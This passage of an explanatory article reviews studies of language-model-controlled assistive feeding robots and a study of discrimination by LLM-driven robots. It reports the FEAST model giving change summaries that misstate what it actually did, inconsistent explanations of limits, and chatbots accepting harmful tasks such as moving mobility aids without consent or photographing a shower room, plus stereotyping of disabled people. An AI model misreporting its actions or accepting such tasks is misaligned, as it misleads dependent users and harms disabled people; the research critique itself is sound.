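2. The language model interprets the text. "Not so much" could mean a shallower dip or fewer dips.
3. The model chooses a setting, but the robot may have only one setting for all sauces.
4. A check accepts or rejects the change.
5. The robot reports the change, and the user has to judge whether it is the right one.

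If the language model fails to translate the user's request correctly into settings, the robot may follow those settings perfectly and still do something the user did not ask for, which is an alignment failure. Engineers can limit the settings so that none is dangerous, but a safe setting can still differ from what the user wanted.

### Forty-six kinds of request

Jenamani and colleagues designed the feeding system FEAST around such requests. They first held 90-minute video calls with 19 people aged 20 to 62 who need help with eating. Their conditions included cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and muscular dystrophy. Two community researchers brought the total to 21. Participants watched videos in which the same robot suited one person and failed another, then discussed their own needs.

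The researchers sorted the answers into 46 types of request, and people often wanted opposite things. One person wanted the robot to go "as fast as it could go" until it neared the head, while another had a breathing tube in the neck and had to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the food during social meals. Another said pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen would feel like losing control. Some expected their needs to change as a disease progressed.

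FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types by the researchers' own count, compared with 17 for the robot Jonathan Ko used at home. The comparison favours FEAST because its designers worked from this list. Ko's robot let him save settings for different places and control the fixed positions where the arm waits, and he made good use of that control. FEAST has neither feature, so a user would have to ask a researcher to change those positions.

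### From a sentence to a behaviour tree

FEAST stores each skill, such as picking up food or offering a drink, as a behaviour tree, which is a structured plan of robot actions. Every step has a name and a description in plain English, and many steps have settings with a fixed range. These are the settings for picking up food:

| Setting | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Speed | Low, medium or high |
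| Wait before continuing automatically | 5 to 100 seconds |
| Ask the user to confirm | Yes or no |

When a user asks the robot to move as fast as possible, the software sends the request to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, along with the behaviour trees and a description of the situation. The model returns a list of changes in a set format, here a high speed in several trees. The software checks that every step and setting on the list exists. If one does not, it sends the error back to the model, up to three times.

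A second check rejects any value outside the permitted range. The model can also add steps to the plan, but only pauses, waits for a gesture, or withdrawals of the arm from a position the researchers have tested. Finally, the model writes a short summary of the changes for the user.

These limits prevent the language model from controlling the arm's motors directly, and the user also has a physical emergency stop. The checks can show that a change is permitted, but not that it is the one the user wanted.

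Users can also invent a gesture by naming it, describing it, and recording three to five examples of making it and as many of not making it. The model then writes a small program to detect the gesture, and the software tunes the program on the recordings. On eight gestures from three people without mobility limitations, these detectors had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for detectors without personal settings. The researchers appear to have calculated the scores on the same recordings they used for tuning, so the detectors would probably do worse at a real meal.

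### Five attempts to set one button

In January 2025 the researchers took FEAST to the two community researchers' homes for five days. Aimee Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take food. Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury and needs the food placed inside his mouth. After a practice meal, each ate one meal alone, one in front of the television and one with company. The arm could switch between a fork, a mug with a straw and a cloth for wiping the mouth.

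By default, the robot treated a nod as the sign that somebody had finished drinking. Whitneck's head dipped when leaning forward for a sip, so the robot took the mug away too soon. Whitneck asked to end sips with a button instead. The table shows how the robot would detect the end of each action after each request, according to its own summaries:

| What Whitneck asked for | Food | Drink | Wiping |
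|---|---|---|---|
| A button for sips | Button | Button | Button |
| Sensing for bites | Sensors | Sensors | Sensors |
| A button only for sips | Button | Button | Button |
| Sensors for bites, but not for sips or wiping | Sensors | Automatic | Automatic |
| Sensors for food, a button for sips and a button for wiping | Sensors | Button | Button |

The first four results were all permitted settings, so they passed the checks. The fifth request worked because it spelled out all three actions. Between attempts, Whitneck asked the robot about the default and the alternatives, and used its answers to word the next request. Jenamani and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that explanations help people recover from the model's mistakes. But five requests was a lot of work for one button, and a researcher also had to coach Whitneck on the wording.

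In Howe's case, the error occurred earlier, before his request reached the model. He was trying to turn off the confirmation pages on his screen, but the model received "Top show continue confirmation pages", and the robot turned the pages on. The first word was presumably "Stop" without its first letter.

Other wishes had no matching setting. Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on the potato wedges and less on the chicken, but FEAST has a single dipping depth for all foods, so the setting had to be changed between bites. When Howe asked for no ketchup on his apple slices, the robot reported that it would dip them only lightly. A researcher noticed that he had been selecting the ketchup on his screen by mistake, which the robot had not detected.

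### A summary that sounded right

An occupational therapist who had not helped to develop FEAST tried it in ten scenarios of their own. In one, the therapist wanted the robot to bring the food without waiting for an open mouth. According to the summary, the robot would now continue "without waiting for your confirmation signal", but the change had only removed a confirmation page from the screen, and the robot would still wait for the mouth to open. A second request had the same result. The therapist then asked directly whether an open mouth was necessary, learned that it was, and got the right change on the third attempt.

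The software gives the model the user's original words when it writes the summary, so the summary can easily repeat the request even when the actual change is different. A user who trusted the summary would keep their mouth closed and wait for food that never came. Showing the setting itself beside the summary, for example "Start when: mouth opens", would expose the mistake without asking the user another question.

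The robot's explanations may also be wrong. It told the therapist that it could bring the wiping cloth no closer than 15 centimetres, although it had accepted 7 centimetres from Whitneck. The researchers may have changed the limit between the trials, but a user would have no way to know. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that a language model also generates the explanations and can make the same kinds of error in them.

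The therapist still rated success at 5 out of 5 and ease at 4.6, and preferred the personalized robot to the standard one in all ten scenarios.

### Six meals in two homes

Over the six home meals, the robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it in 70 of 76. Researchers stepped in 18 times. Fifteen of these interventions dealt with hardware or the web page, and only one with a fault in the personalization. The researchers abandoned another meal with Howe after the arm fell, probably because of a drop in voltage.

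The users needed more help with language than the number of interventions indicates. They asked the researchers 20 questions, several of them about how to word a request or what a setting meant. They could have asked the robot many of these, but they could open the page for doing so from only one screen.

Both users said the robot gave them more control over their meals than their professional caregivers did. Howe also found it easier to tell the robot what he wanted. Both users had helped design FEAST and co-authored the paper, so a newcomer might find this harder.

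Being able to change the settings helped. When eating with others, Howe replaced the usual open-mouth signal with one he had invented, holding his mouth open for five seconds, so that talking would not bring the fork. Whitneck kept the standard signal because ordinary talking did not open the mouth wide enough to trigger it. A signal chosen to suit one of them would probably have been wrong for the other.

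Some settings caused trouble even though the robot applied them correctly. At the social meal, Whitneck had the robot wait 100 seconds before continuing by itself, then spent the conversation watching the countdown. Whitneck planned to set the timer "much longer" next time, but the check allows no more than 100 seconds. A researcher had to explain that the alternative was to turn the automatic step off.

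Howe had set the robot to finish wiping when he held his head still, and he had muted its voice at that meal. With the cloth against his mouth, he could not see the screen showing what the robot was waiting for. He suggested a small display on the gripper, or a way to ask, "Hey robot, what am I supposed to do right now?"

### Giving orders to an Obi

In a simpler design, the language model writes instructions for the next few spoonfuls. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) did this with an Obi feeding robot. The user says "Hey Obi", waits for a beep and gives an order. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then writes a few lines of code using a short list of commands, such as scooping from a bowl, scraping its sides or pausing. The arm follows fixed paths, and the software limits its speed.

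In early tests, the model sometimes missed steps that an order implied but did not state. When asked for a scoop of food, it sometimes filled the spoon but did not bring it to the mouth. When asked to scrape the bowl and then feed the person, it sometimes brought an empty spoon. If somebody wanted several scoops, it might move the spoon away before they had eaten the first. A human carer would not need to be told any of this, but the researchers had to write it into the model's instructions, including a four-second pause at the mouth.

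The model also responded inconsistently to vague requests. When users asked the robot to move "a little faster", the model sometimes added 5 degrees per second to the arm's speed and sometimes 20. Users often missed the small change and were confused by the large one. The researchers replaced the range of 0 to 80 degrees per second with a scale from 0 to 5. This made the changes more consistent, but each step on the new scale is 16 degrees per second, so a user who wants a slight change may get a large one.

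Eleven non-disabled residents of an independent living facility, aged 72 to 91, tested the final version. Only six got a quick scoop of food on their first attempt, but within three attempts all eleven were able to order a scoop from one bowl followed by a scoop from another. Speech recognition transcribed "granola" as "Renola" and "three scoops" as "the rescoops". When people spoke before the beep, the system missed the start of their order.

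Participants judged whether the robot had done what they asked, and their judgments did not always match the code. Some thought nothing had changed when the model had written the right code, while others were satisfied when the code was wrong. When changes in speed or scoop size are small, watching the robot is evidently not a reliable way to tell whether the code is correct.

Six participants had trouble getting the amount of food they wanted. This was a capability failure because the model could choose a deeper scoop, but the Obi cannot detect how much food is left in the bowl, so a "large" scoop might still come up small.

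Participants still liked the system. Their median rating for feeling in control was 7 out of 7, and one said that a sense of control would be very important to somebody incapacitated. But none of them depended on the robot to eat, and Padmanabha and colleagues call for tests with people who do.

Kashyap and colleagues report that ambiguous commands can cause unintended behaviour in VoicePilot and that its responses can be delayed. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters when somebody asks for yoghurt, but it could matter when they tell the robot to pause or stop, and those commands also go through speech recognition and the language model. A stop command should have a faster route, such as FEAST's physical button.

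Much stronger language models have replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A current model would probably interpret "only when taking a sip" correctly, and might interpret "top" as "stop". It still could not set a different dipping depth for each food if the robot had only one depth setting for all of them, or determine how much yoghurt was left in the bowl.

### Saying it in your own words

FEAST and VoicePilot users mostly had to notice a problem and describe it while they ate. The ten adults with paralysis in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* gave their opinions in advance. They watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and expressed their preferences about its speed, distance and notifications in three ways:

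| Method | What the person did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Paired comparisons | Chose the better of two versions, up to 153 times | Stopped at 30 min |
| Own words | Said or typed what they thought of the robot | 6 min 16 s |

People completed about 41 comparisons in half an hour, so the full set would have taken nearly two hours. This is a serious problem for preference learning, because Tien and colleagues' simulated feeding robot needed many thousands of comparisons.

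Participants found using their own words less burdensome than the comparisons on every measure. They also found it less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although it took two minutes longer. It scored slightly worse than the questionnaire on effort and frustration, mainly because of one person who had just completed the comparisons. The paper calls the reduction in workload significant but reports no statistical test.

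The comparison method was also easy to beat because it worked through every possible pair, whereas CRED picks the most informative ones. For three settings, the questionnaire may be enough. Free speech should become more useful as the number of settings grows, since researchers would otherwise have to write a new questionnaire for each ability they add.

A language model turns the answers into rules by first sorting each person's words into categories that occupational therapists use. It then writes a preference with a reason, and converts that into a series of yes-or-no questions for the robot. The reason matters because somebody who says "that scared me, it's too fast!" might need a slower robot or only a warning before it moves. In early tests without this stage, the model made serious logical errors.

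The model writes ten versions of the rules, and a second language model picks the one with the best structure. In a test on 360 deliberately damaged sets of rules, the second model scored them with 97% accuracy. However, it does not assess whether the rules suit the person, so a clear, complete rule that has the robot approach from the side the person hates would still get full marks.

Human reviewers therefore had to check the meaning. Two experts found all 42 of the model's stated preferences in the final rules. Participants mostly agreed that the settings were appropriate, and three occupational therapists judged that the rules were safe and matched what people had said.

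No robot carried out the rules, so participants approved a plan they had never experienced. A person steered the arm in the videos, and the study did not cover handovers or feeding. All participants could speak or type, which many people who need such robots cannot do easily. Their feedback ranged from four to 226 words. The shortest response could not have covered much about speed, distance and notifications, so the model must have filled in most of that person's preferences.

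The therapists criticized the model for not adjusting some settings based on the diagnosis alone, before the person had mentioned a problem. A therapist might well make such adjustments, but can also watch the patient and ask questions, whereas a model that has only the name of a condition may fall back on a stereotype.

### What older models assumed about disabled people

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, looked for such stereotypes by adding short descriptions of people to instructions for robots. A version of GPT-3.5 gave the robot a sad face when it met a "paralyzed" person and a happy or surprised one for most other people. It also rated blind, mute and paralysed people as less trustworthy partners for a task. When the robot needed help cooking dinner, the model nearly always had it ask the non-disabled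 person, whatever the other person's disability.

The study's second part tested four chatbots available in December 2023. The prompt described a language model controlling a robot with arms and a vision system, then listed tasks. The chatbot had to say whether each task was acceptable and how difficult it would be. The tasks included 31 harmful ones, along with ordinary chores such as making coffee and washing dishes.

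| Chatbot | Harmful tasks marked acceptable |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat, using Llama 2 | 10 |
| ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 | 8 |
| Google's Gemini | 3 |
| Microsoft's Copilot, using GPT-4 | 1 |

All four models accepted the task of moving people's mobility aids into a corner, with no mention of their permission. It was the only harmful task that Copilot accepted.

The wording probably had a lot to do with this. All four chatbots rejected a task labelled as sexual predation, but two of them accepted taking pictures of a shower room every 15 minutes. They recognized a harm better when it was named than when it was only described, and a description such as moving a wheelchair into a corner can sound like ordinary tidying.

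Taking away a wheelchair is an injury to its owner, because somebody who cannot walk may be unable to reach the toilet, the telephone or the door until another person brings it back. Azeem and colleagues cite a saying among wheelchair users that "breaking my wheelchair is like breaking my legs", and note that repeatedly taking away a person's mobility aid can be a hate crime in the United Kingdom. A force threshold does not protect against this harm, because the robot never touches the person.

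Whether a robot should move a wheelchair depends on whether the owner agrees. Moving it is often harmless. The owner may want it in the corner for the night, and a robot that refused would be failing them too. Azeem and colleagues reasonably treat the move as unacceptable when nothing is said about the owner's agreement. The best response would be to ask, but the chatbots had to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

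A written judgement is limited evidence about what a robot would do. The tests involved no robot, and each chatbot rated the tasks for acceptability only once, so the results do not show how often it would make the same mistake. Azeem and colleagues apply a strict rule, borrowed from aircraft testing, that a single failure makes a system unsafe. This is sensible for a robot that will attempt anything it is told to do. FEAST, however, could not take away a wheelchair even if its language model rated the task acceptable, because none of its skills involves moving one.

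The opposite error is also possible. A model might reject the mobility-aid task in writing, then have a cleaning robot carry off a walking frame along with the shoes while clearing the bedroom floor. The written test would miss this because nobody would have asked the robot to take the frame.

The study appeared in a journal in 2025, and Lindahl (2025) reported that the researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation and medicine. Newer models have since replaced all four chatbots, so the scores are weak evidence of how a robot built today would behave. A more informative test would put a current model in charge of a simulated robot in a room with a wheelchair user, and vary whether the owner, a visitor or nobody had asked the robot to move the chair.
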